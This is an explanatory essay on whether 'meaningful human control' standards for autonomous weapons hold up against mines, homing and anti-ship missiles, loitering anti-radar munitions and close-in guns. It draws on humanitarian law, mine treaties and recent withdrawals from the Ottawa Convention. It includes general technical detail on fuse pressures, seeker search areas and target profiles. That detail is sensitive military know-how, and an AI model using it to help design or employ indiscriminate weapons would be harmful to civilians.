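# Mines, homing missiles and close-in guns as a test of human control standards for weapons

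## What a human control standard asks of a weapon

A human control standard is a rule about what people must know, decide or be able to do for the use of a weapon to be acceptable. Diplomats and campaigners began to propose such rules for autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can pick out a target and strike it without anyone approving the strike. The best-known formula, "meaningful human control", comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), in which Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, urged the UK government to commit to such control over individual attacks. Article 36 (2015) later explained that "meaningful" control required more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

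States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. In November 2013 Article 36 asked at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). The CCW is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The phrase "meaningful human control" then spread without its ending, "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that people could now take it to mean control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2026 the CCW's members gave their expert group two more years to develop an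 instrument on autonomous weapons but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Critics argue that existing weapons make any wording of a human control standard unworkable. A strict standard requires a person to judge each target at the time of attack, and mines, some homing missiles and the automatic guns that protect ships all fail it. A loose standard requires only an informed decision to launch the weapon or switch it on. Almost anything passes, including a hypothetical machine that hunts people through a city, because somebody always switches it on. *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a strict standard that large numbers of accepted weapons fail has almost certainly missed what is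 new about future ones. Campaigners partly agree with the critics about loose standards. Article 36 wrote that a person will always set some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough control.

### The steps of an attack

In any attack, someone or something has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target, and engage it, which means applying force to it. Military usage divides this work more finely. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list acquiring, tracking, cueing, aiming, prioritising, timing the shot, homing and detonation among the tasks that a machine may take over. Machines have done some of these since the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, so they advise asking which tasks a person performs and which a machine performs, rather than calling a whole weapon autonomous without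 saying in what respect. They observe that a mine and a toaster both run on simple mechanical switches with no human involved after activation. The mine is more dangerous because of the task it performs.

In a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes at length, the British Ministry of Defence imagined an unmanned aircraft that patrols an area in search of a particular type of target and reports each contact to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The aircraft finds the object and makes a first identification, and a person selects it. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The sensors and the missile could stay the same, but the aircraft would select the target instead of the supervisor.

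Most of the dispute is over what counts as selecting a target. A pilot who fires a homing missile at one particular aircraft has selected a target, even though the missile steers itself there. Someone who launches a weapon to look for any enemy radar in a wide area has selected only a class of targets. Scharre and Horowitz separate these two cases by calling a weapon autonomous only when no person has decided on the specific targets it engages.

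### Activation, target profiles and supervision

Activation is the last human act needed before a weapon can strike. Engagement is the use of force against a particular target. With a rifle, the two happen almost at once. A soldier activates a mine by laying and arming it, but the engagement happens only when somebody steps on it or drives over it. One activation can therefore lead to no engagements, one or many. The US definition of an autonomous weapon uses this distinction. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that since 2012 the definition has described a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by its operator.

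Once activated, the weapon relies on a target profile, the sensor pattern that triggers a strike. The pattern may be a weight on a pressure plate, a heat source, a radar return or the speed and direction of an approaching object. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in its present form in December 2025, stresses that such a profile describes a general type of thing, so the user cannot know in advance which member of the type will set the weapon off, or exactly when and where.

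For a profile to produce a strike on the proper target, the pattern must correspond to things that an army may lawfully attack, the sensor must detect it accurately, the software or fuse must respond as designed, and the munition must hit what the sensor picked out. Even a perfectly reliable mechanism does not make up for a badly chosen pattern. For example, an anti-personnel mine that explodes under any footstep is working properly when a farmer sets it off.

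People can also monitor a weapon after activating it, to differing degrees. In the standard vocabulary, which Scharre and Horowitz use, a human is "in the loop" when a person decides on the specific targets, "on the loop" when the machine selects and engages targets but a person monitors it and can halt it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can do so. Monitoring a weapon doesn't always allow a person to stop it. A crew may follow a missile on radar all the way to its target but have no control over it because they cannot recall it.

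Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors of defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement, although they can shut the system down before it makes more. An older American definition, which they reproduce, allows for this. It requires that operators be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is much weaker than requiring a veto over each shot. A control standard should therefore consider not only whether somebody supervises a weapon, but also how long the supervisor has to intervene and what the supervisor can see in that time.

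### Three rules, and the people they bind

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks with any weapon. Its rule of distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC explains that a civilian truck requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while that use lasts. A similar truck full of fleeing civilians is protected throughout, but a weapon that identifies targets by the shape of the truck will treat the two alike. Tanks, warships and missiles are easier cases because they are military objectives by nature, whatever they are doing.

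Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Striking an enemy radar beside a road may be lawful when the road is empty but unlawful while a column of refugees is passing. The military advantage can change too, since destroying the radar may help an attacker a great deal on the morning of an air raid and very little a week later.

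The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. When a commander can choose between a weapon that an operator can stop and one that acts too fast for anybody to intervene, the rule may, in the ICRC's view, require the one that can be stopped, if it is feasible to use and would spare civilians.

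All three rules bind people. The main treaty text on precautions is explicitly addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC adds that states and armed groups are abstractions that can obey the law only through human decisions and actions. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but the ICRC holds that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. Article 36 argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes a moral judgement, because nobody can say at what point one outweighs the other. It also argues that the law draws its force from people who could break the rules and choose to keep them.

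The British ministry held a different view in 2011. It wrote that an attack without higher human authority would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and the rules of engagement were satisfied, although it expected distinction and proportionality to be very hard for a machine. The disagreement is over whether applying these rules means reaching the right answer or taking responsibility for a judgement. If a machine always reached the verdict of a careful commander, the ministry's reasoning would give no grounds for objection, but Article 36 would still object that no moral agent was applying the rules. Better software cannot settle that disagreement, and the ICRC itself acknowledges that states differ over which limits follow from existing law.

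If people must apply the rules, and a weapon selects its own target after the last human act, then people must apply the rules before they activate the weapon. In support of this, the ICRC argues that an attack begins at activation, because no person is making a decision when the sensor later finds a match, so nobody could apply the rules then. It concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

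A soldier who fires at one tank has one situation to assess, but someone who activates a weapon that finds its own target must be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful. That judgement has to cover the weapon's whole area and the full time it stays active, allowing for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight constraints. The duty to cancel an attack also continues after activation, and instructions given in advance do not fulfil it on their own. A weapon that a supervisor can halt therefore leaves room for legal judgement that an unattended one does not.

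How strict a standard is when it demands human judgement "for each attack" depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepted in 2013 that an individual attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh thought about target, context and effects. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, though it lets a commander weigh the advantage of a strike in the light of a larger operation when the strikes belong together, as when several munitions are used against the radars of a single air-defence system. The same sortie could therefore contain one attack on one count and ten on the other.

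### From the last human decision to the strike

How much the user has to foresee depends heavily on time. A close-in gun, which shoots down missiles at short range, leaves the least time. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, and Scharre and Horowitz explain that militaries use automatic modes where a person could not approve each shot and still defend effectively. The crew may have switched the automatic mode on hours earlier, but because a supervisor has been watching, the last chance to decide comes seconds before the gun fires. An incoming missile will not become a civilian object in that time, but the system may have misidentified the object from the start, or something else may have moved into the line of fire, and the supervisor has too little time to notice.

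For a homing missile, the gap between launch and impact usually lasts minutes. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that the HARM, an American anti-radar missile with a range of 90 kilometres and a speed above 1,200 kilometres an hour, is in the air for about four and a half minutes. In that time civilians can approach the radar or its crew can start to surrender, and the person who fired may have no way to call the missile back. But that person chose a particular radar a few minutes earlier and knew something about its surroundings.

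The same paper compares it with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, and whoever launches it has no particular radar in mind. Some cruise missiles also fly for hours, but to a place that a person picked, where planners can at least estimate who is likely to be nearby. A longer gap therefore does not always mean that the user knows less about the target, and a standard that measured only time would put the cruise missile and the Harpy in the same class.

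A mine can stay active for months or years if nothing disarms it. In that time the front may move, the unit that laid the mine may leave, or the war may end and farmers may return to the field. Whoever laid it had to apply distinction and proportionality to people who might not come near it for a decade, and afterwards there may be nobody on hand to suspend the attack. The user does know where the mine is, because it stays in place. Scharre and Horowitz count this in its favour, but add that it preserves control only while the army keeps accurate records and holds the ground.

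## Mines and the limits placed on them since 1907

Governments restricted sea mines in 1907, set time limits for some land mines in 1996 and banned one kind of mine completely in 1997. This history is a problem for critics who treat mines simply as accepted weapons.

### How a mine replaces a decision with a trigger

Whoever lays a mine chooses the place, the type of fuse and, on some models, how long the mine stays live, but not the target. The next object that matches the target profile sets off the explosion.

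The target profile of a land mine is usually a weight. According to the ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), anti-personnel mines detonate under a pressure of 0.5 to 50 kilograms, while anti-vehicle mines normally need 100 to 300 kilograms. A mine that detonates at 10 kilograms will therefore go off under a 20-kilogram child or a 90-kilogram soldier. Someone on foot will not normally set off an anti-vehicle mine, but a bus or a loaded tractor will.

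Sea mines vary more. A contact mine, the oldest kind, explodes when any hull strikes it, whether the ship is a battleship, a trawler or a hospital ship. An influence mine has sensors that react to a passing ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure it causes. Engineers can set an influence mine to disregard small craft, to let several ships go by before it explodes, or to stay inert for some days after being laid. These settings narrow the target profile, although a large freighter and a large warship can still produce similar readings.

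The American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine whose name is short for "encapsulated torpedo", narrows the target profile further. It is moored in deep water and uses acoustic sensors to detect submarines and screen out surface ships. When it detects a submarine, it releases a homing torpedo. Almost all submarines are warships, so this profile comes close to matching a class of military objectives by nature. It doesn't reliably separate enemy submarines from friendly or neutral ones, so the navy that lays the mine has to keep its own boats out of the area.

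A crew activates a contact mine, an influence mine or a CAPTOR when laying it. Better sensors reduce the number of wrong objects that can cause an explosion, but no person looks at the vessel first. Scharre and Horowitz saw an advantage in mines because the user knows where they are. The CAPTOR loses some of that advantage because its torpedo can hit something well away from where the mine is moored.

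### Hague Convention VIII, 1907

The earliest of these treaties, Hague Convention VIII, dealt only with contact mines at sea. Its drafters conceded in the preamble that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" such mines, so they restricted them instead (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian). Under Article I, an unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo when it has missed.

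Each of these rules requires the weapon to become harmless once its user no longer knows what it is likely to hit. A sailor who anchors a mine in a channel has some idea of which ships use the channel. If the cable snaps, the mine may drift into a distant shipping lane, where that knowledge no longer helps. The drafters used the word "control" without defining it, much as diplomats do now.

Article II prohibits laying contact mines off an enemy's coasts and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping. A navy could evade this rule by naming any other purpose. Article III requires belligerents to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. Article IV puts the same duties on neutral states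 that mine their own coasts, and Article V requires each state to do its utmost to remove its mines when the war ends.

The convention had little direct force. Article VI allowed states without suitable mines to go on using the older ones until they could convert them, and Article VII made the whole convention inapplicable unless every belligerent was a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and that it effectively leaves out influence mines. But it also finds that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice, on sea mines.

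### Amended Protocol II, 1996

The CCW has had a protocol on land mines since 1980. France asked for a review in 1993 because civilian casualties were mounting. Talks in Vienna deadlocked in 1995, and negotiators in Geneva then agreed on the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It covers mines on land and excludes anti-ship mines.

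The protocol applies the rules of distinction and proportionality to the act of laying the mine. Article 3 defines indiscriminate use as any "placement" that is not directed against a military objective, uses a delivery method that cannot be directed at one, or may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. It also lists what an army must consider when taking precautions, including the effect of mines on local civilians "for the duration of the minefield". The soldier who lays a mine must therefore judge in advance the harm it may do for as long as it lasts. The ICRC now holds that people who activate autonomous weapons must also make this judgment in advance.

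Under Article 5, an army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either use mines that stop working by themselves or mark and fence the area, post soldiers to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before it leaves. Article 6 requires all anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to stop working by themselves, since an army can't easily fence the area where they land.

The protocol's Technical Annex sets numerical limits on how many mines may fail to stop working. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up after a set time, and a separate self-deactivation feature makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with both features together no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000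 may fail to self-destruct in the first 30 days. If all 1,000 do fail, self-deactivation must disable at least 990 of them by the end of the 120 days.

Recording rules are meant to protect people who come across the mines later. For minefields laid by hand, the army must fix the location by at least two reference points and record the type, number, fuse, lifetime and laying date of the mines, with the exact position of each one where feasible. For scattered mines, it need only record the estimated area, the number and type, the date and time of laying and the self-destruction period. After hostilities, each side must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its records for ground it no longer holds, although either side may delay this until neither has forces on the other's territory.

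The rules have large gaps. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the annex sets no failure rates for them. Anti-vehicle mines laid by hand need no timer. Article 5 also releases an army from its duty to fence and monitor the mined area if the enemy drives it off the ground, which is when the mines are most likely to go unwatched. The side that takes the ground must maintain the protections as far as it can.

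The ICRC doubted that armies would follow such rules in combat. Military experts it had commissioned examined 26 conflicts since the beginning of the Second World War and found that forces had rarely used anti-personnel mines in line with the legal and military requirements of the time. Even well-trained professional armies found compliance extremely difficult. The ICRC was campaigning for a ban, and the study predates the stricter 1996 rules, but it is still evidence against relying on fences, maps and records alone. The protocol took effect in December 1998 and had 106 parties in July 2025, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*.

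### The Ottawa Convention, 1997

From 1990 the ICRC and other humanitarian organisations documented very high numbers of civilian mine casualties, many of them in places where there was no fighting or the war had ended. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) recounts that more than 40 states supported a total ban by the time the 1996 talks closed. Canada invited those states to Ottawa to plan one. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly called for a ban treaty by 157 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. Negotiators in Oslo adopted the text in September 1997, and 121 states signed it that December. The ICRC described this as the first time states had used humanitarian law to completely ban a weapon already in widespread use.

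According to the preamble of the Ottawa Convention, these mines kill or maim "hundreds of people every week", mostly civilians and especially children. Even two hundred a week would be more than 10,000 a year. In Article 1, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the mines. Articles 4 and 5 give each party four years to destroy its stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear the ground it controls. A party may keep a minimum number of mines for training in detection and clearance.

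Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one that is meant to go off because of a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and that will disable, wound or kill. The ICRC explains that this includes "smart" mines that destroy or disable themselves after a set period, even though Amended Protocol II had treated a timer as an adequate safeguard.

The ban does not cover command-detonated mines, because the victim doesn't set them off. A party may use the American Claymore, which throws steel balls in one direction, if a soldier fires it by pressing a switch after seeing who is coming. It may not use a Claymore fired by a tripwire. The explosive, the steel balls and the wounds are the same, but the victim sets off the mine without a soldier deciding to fire.

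Amended Protocol II's rules on anti-personnel mines covered only those "primarily designed" to explode because of a person. The ICRC feared that states would claim another primary purpose for mines that both people and vehicles could set off. The Ottawa Convention drops "primarily", so it bans these dual-purpose mines. But a mine designed to be set off only by vehicles may carry an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when somebody tampers with it. A person can therefore still trigger a lawful mine, for example while trying to clear it.

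### The Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and afterwards behave much like mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in 2008, bans these weapons. Its definition excludes a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

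The German SMArt and Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shells meet the conditions for exemption from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Each releases two submunitions, which scan the ground for a vehicle as they descend and fire a metal slug into it from above. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon works in a similar way but releases ten submunitions with four warheads each, which is too many to qualify.

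A gunner who fires a SMArt shell picks an area where he believes there are armoured vehicles, but he does not pick the vehicle. By Scharre and Horowitz's test, the submunition selects its own target after the last human act, so it would fail a strict control standard. The states that negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treated the sensor as a reason to exempt the munition, since a submunition that looks for a vehicle is less likely to kill a passer-by than one that explodes wherever it lands. The search also lasts seconds and covers a small patch of ground.

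### What these treaties ban and what they limit

The Ottawa Convention is best read as a ban on a trigger that responds to any human being, adopted after such mines had killed and maimed civilians on a very large scale. Its definition of an anti-personnel mine covers short-lived mines and leaves out mines that a soldier fires, which gives some support to a broader reading, that states banned the mine because its victim triggers it. But anti-vehicle mines are also triggered by their victims, and they remain lawful. The preamble refers to casualties, unnecessary suffering and the distinction between civilians and combatants, and never mentions human decision or control.

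States have kept weapons whose triggers respond to something closer to a military object, but have set limits on them. Some limit time, such as the one-hour rule of 1907 and the 30-day and 120-day rules of 1996. Fences, maps and danger zones limit the place, and the 2008 requirement of a single target object limits the target. Diplomats later developed limits of this kind into a general account of control over autonomous weapons, and the ICRC drew on the mine ban for its own proposals.

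The record partly supports the critics' objection that a strict standard wrongly condemns accepted weapons. Critics can't cite the anti-personnel mine as an example, because most states have condemned it. But those states chose to keep anti-vehicle mines and sensor-fused shells, which a strict standard also forbids.

### Casualties since the ban

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the 2026 edition of the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*. Of these, 1,955 were killed, 4,930 were injured and 44 met a fate researchers could not establish, according to the French news agency AFP in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). The total was about 10 per cent higher than the 6,279 reported for 2024 in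 Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

The count of 6,929 works out at about 133 people a week, below the "hundreds" of 1997. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Monitor counts only recorded casualties and includes people hurt by anti-vehicle mines and unexploded shells. Human Rights Watch reports that at least 84 per cent of the casualties, or 5,078 people, were civilians. That number is only 73 per cent of the full count because, according to AFP, the 84 per cent applies to people whose status was known. Half of the civilian casualties whose age was known were children.

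Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, and both the army and its opponents there are still laying mines. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half from the year before. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the Syrian increase to civilians who went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. The people who laid those mines may have judged that civilians had left the area. Even if they were right, this was no longer true once families returned after the war.

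A timer would have prevented some of these deaths, but it does not stop mines from being laid in the wrong place. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the Monitor's finding that American forces may have used GATOR mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. These are anti-vehicle mines that aircraft scatter and that destroy themselves after a preset period. The finding is based on geolocated imagery, and the White House refused to comment on an earlier report by investigators that the mines had been used.

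### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are the first states to leave the Ottawa Convention. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five departures the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

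All five governments pointed to Russia, which never joined the mine ban and has mined Ukraine heavily since its full-scale invasion in 2022. Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty* reports that the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said in a joint statement that they "unanimously recommend withdrawing". The Los Angeles Times quotes the five as citing the "security situation in our region". Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have said Poland might lay mines along its borders and sell them to allies.

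Ukraine is a different case because it cannot leave the treaty while it is at war with Russia. Article 20 allows a party to withdraw on six months' notice, but if the party is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war. UN News (2025) reports that the government argues it may suspend some obligations during an international armed conflict, which the Monitor disputes. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine has made and used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones drop.

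The exits weaken the convention as evidence that a ban will hold when keeping it becomes a military disadvantage. The members that left were neighbours of a hostile power that uses mines freely, and many of those that stayed have had no comparable reason to reconsider. A future ban on some autonomous weapon would face the same pressure if one side's enemy refused to join. But Lebanon joined the convention in the middle of a conflict, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined outside one, so total membership has fallen by only two, to 162. Of those members, 157 report that they hold no stockpile.

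The exits are much weaker evidence that the original judgement was mistaken. The reported reasons are about Russia and the need for defence, not about whether a pressure fuse can tell a soldier from a farmer or whether the decision to lay a mine gives a person enough control over whom it kills. A government can believe that a weapon is indiscriminate and still decide that it needs the weapon. The judgement was also never universal, because China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty.

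Under Article 20, a state that withdraws keeps its duties under the rest of humanitarian law, and Amended Protocol II still binds any of the five that accepted it. These mines would then be limited rather than banned, an older method that most states abandoned for them because of its weaknesses. If Poland scattered all 15 million of its planned mines from a distance and they only just met the 1996 standard, up to 15,000 would still be live after 120 days. Mines laid by hand behind a marked and guarded fence would need no timer.

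## Homing missiles and close-in guns: who decides what, and when

A soldier who lays a mine chooses where it goes but not what it hits. With the first homing weapons, the crew picked out an enemy vessel and the weapon only corrected their aim. Over the next seventy years, engineers built weapons that flew longer, searched wider areas and reacted faster, and some of these changes moved the choice of target from the crew to the machine.

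### Homing torpedoes and their successors

One of the earliest homing weapons, the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz argue that submariners used it much as earlier armies used rocks and arrows. They patrolled until they found an enemy ship and fired at that ship, because a torpedo launched into empty ocean would have been wasted. American aircraft dropped a similar weapon, the Mk-24 "Fido", on German submarines from May 1943, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

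The crew chose the target ship, when to fire and in which direction, and the Wren torpedo steered itself over the last stretch. Because it homed in on propeller noise, it could have followed a different ship if that ship had been nearer when the microphones switched on.

Later weapons kept this arrangement with other sensors. In 1945 the US Navy used the BAT, a glide bomb with its own radar, against ships, and the heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile first saw combat in 1958. Other guided weapons, such as GPS-guided bombs, fly to a set place whether or not the target is still there, so the person who releases one has to judge who will be at that spot when it lands. With weapons that home on heat, noise or radar returns, more than one object may produce the right signal.

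Guidance also made weapons far more accurate. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets, while CNAS puts the average miss of a modern guided weapon at tens of feet or less. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that homing and automated identification have given people more control over force. This counts against any control standard strict enough to exclude homing, since bomber crews in 1944 chose every target but usually missed.

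### Lock-on before launch and after launch

In modern air combat a pilot often fires at an aircraft that is too far away to see. In the sequence Scharre and Horowitz describe, a computer picks out a possible target on radar and passes it to the pilot, who considers its height and speed, the general situation and the reply to an "identification friend or foe" signal. If the pilot decides that the aircraft is an enemy, he fires. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) point out in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, their survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that a reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the system cannot confirm that one is hostile.

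With lock-on before launch, the missile receives data on a particular aircraft before it leaves the rail, and its seeker (the sensor in its nose) follows that aircraft. The pilot has chosen a single target, though the pilot may have misidentified it and enemy decoys may draw the seeker away.

With lock-on after launch, the missile has no data on the particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes on whatever there meets its parameters. Air forces use this method when the target is beyond the seeker's range at launch. The pilot's choice of target holds only if the chosen aircraft is the only thing in the seeker's view that meets those parameters. Pilots try to ensure this through tactics and launch procedures, so control comes from how they use the missile rather than from the missile itself.

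The launch point of an anti-ship missile affects how large an area its seeker must search. If a crew fires at a ship 50 kilometres away with a missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour, the flight takes 200 seconds. In that time, a ship doing 54 kilometres an hour (about 29 knots) can travel three kilometres in any direction, so it will be within three kilometres of where the crew last located it. If the seeker switches on ten kilometres short of that place and scans 20 degrees to either side, it covers a strip about seven kilometres wide there, which is just enough to find the ship wherever it has gone.

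From 400 kilometres, the same missile needs almost 27 minutes and the ship can move 24 kilometres. At eight times the distance, the circle the ship could be in is 64 times as large, about 1,800 square kilometres instead of 28. The crew can shrink this area by firing from closer, or by sending corrections if the missile has a data link. They can also set the seeker to switch on later or to look through a narrower angle. Both settings leave fewer other ships in view, but make the missile more likely to miss the intended one.

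A simple lock-on-after-launch missile has no record of which ship the crew meant to hit. If another ship is in view, the missile homes on a return that fits its criteria, and a large freighter may fit them as well as a destroyer does. Only the crew's knowledge of the surrounding traffic protects the freighter. A crew that fires at a warship without knowing what other ships are nearby cannot be confident that the missile will hit the ship they chose.

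The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, was an extreme case of this problem. The crew fired it along a bearing, with an estimate of the range. If the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched by radar the whole area that the target ship could have reached at top speed. The crew intended to hit a particular ship, but the missile might attack any ship in that area that matched. CNAS groups it with loitering weapons for this reason. The navy never used it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s.

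Two newer missiles narrow the target profile instead of the search. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, which SIPRI dates to 2012, identifies a ship's class by comparing what its infrared seeker detects with a library of ship silhouettes and heat models that operators build from photographs. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of an accidental attack on a civilian ship at close to zero, a claim that Boulanin and Verbruggen report without an independent test. Even if the claim is right, the missile might still attack a neutral navy's warship of the same class as its target.

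The British Dual-Mode Brimstone, from 2008, attacks armoured vehicles and reportedly uses detailed radar images to reject cars, buses and buildings. Its operator can assign it an area instead of a vehicle, but has to judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly troops are there. Nobody can recall the missile, although the operator can choose to guide it with a laser. Several Brimstones fired together can divide the vehicles among themselves. An operator using the area mode knows about as much as the user of a loitering weapon, but the missile searches for a much shorter time.

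Some critics say that any missile with a seeker selects its own target. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, by that definition, autonomous weapons would be nearly three-quarters of a century old and the whole debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This shows that the definition would be inconvenient, not that it is wrong. They argue more convincingly that a homing missile fired without a known target will probably run out of fuel before it finds one, so its user needs to find a target first. This gives a crew a strong reason to aim carefully, but the missile can still hit the ship next to the one they aimed at, and the reason gets weaker as missiles become able to search for longer.

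In 2021, CNAS conceded part of the critics' point, writing that American forces had for decades let weapons select and strike targets in the last stage of an attack, especially beyond the user's line of sight. CNAS distinguishes homing missiles from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person picks the target or group of targets before activating a homing missile, but activates an autonomous weapon before a target is picked. US policy classes homing missiles used this way as semi-autonomous.

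A person can choose a group of targets without choosing which of them each warhead will hit. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which American aircraft dropped in Iraq in 2003, spreads its 40 warheads over an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres. The aircrew chose the column of tanks but not which tank each warhead would hit. If a civilian lorry had been caught in the column, its only protection would have been the warheads' laser and infrared sensors.

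### Loitering anti-radar munitions

The Israeli Harpy is launched before it finds a target, the reverse of the usual order in a missile attack, and can search for radars for hours. Before launch the operators set an area, a route and the kinds of radar to attack. The Harpy flies to the area by satellite navigation or along a programmed path and only then switches on its seeker. When it detects a radar that meets its criteria, it dives into the radar. Some later versions can also follow a list of priorities and turn to secondary targets if they can't find the first kind. SIPRI's dataset lists loitering times of two hours for the Harpy, six for its successor, the Harop, and nine for the Harpy NG.

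Scharre and Horowitz note that the seeker on a weapon like the Harpy may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The difference is in what the operator knows. Someone who fires a HARM, the fast anti-radar missile, has to know of a particular radar, while someone who launches a Harpy may not know how many radars are in the area, whether any will transmit that day, or who lives next to them.

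The narrow target profile makes up for part of this. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, so reliably recognising its signal resolves much of the question of distinction. But the signal carries no information about the people around the antenna, so whoever chooses the area and the hours has to judge proportionality for every place in the area where a radar might stand.

The Harop and the Harpy NG also have a mode in which a person watches through a camera and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that operators seem to use the fully autonomous mode only against air defences. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with a person approving each attack. Whether or not the operator's judgement was right, neither a radar seeker nor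 a library of vehicle shapes could have distinguished that bus from one full of civilians.

Several governments began developing similar weapons but abandoned them. The American LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence officials thought the risk of it attacking the wrong target was too high, particularly as the search became longer or wider. According to CNAS, a data link could have solved the problem, but would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam. SIPRI adds that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times, and that the dispute over autonomous targeting was a key reason American, British and German projects ended.

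LOCAAS ended in 2007, six years before Article 36 asked the UK government to commit to meaningful human control. So at least one armed force had found this kind of weapon hard to accept, though no treaty required it to. Not every state shared this unease, and Israel sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

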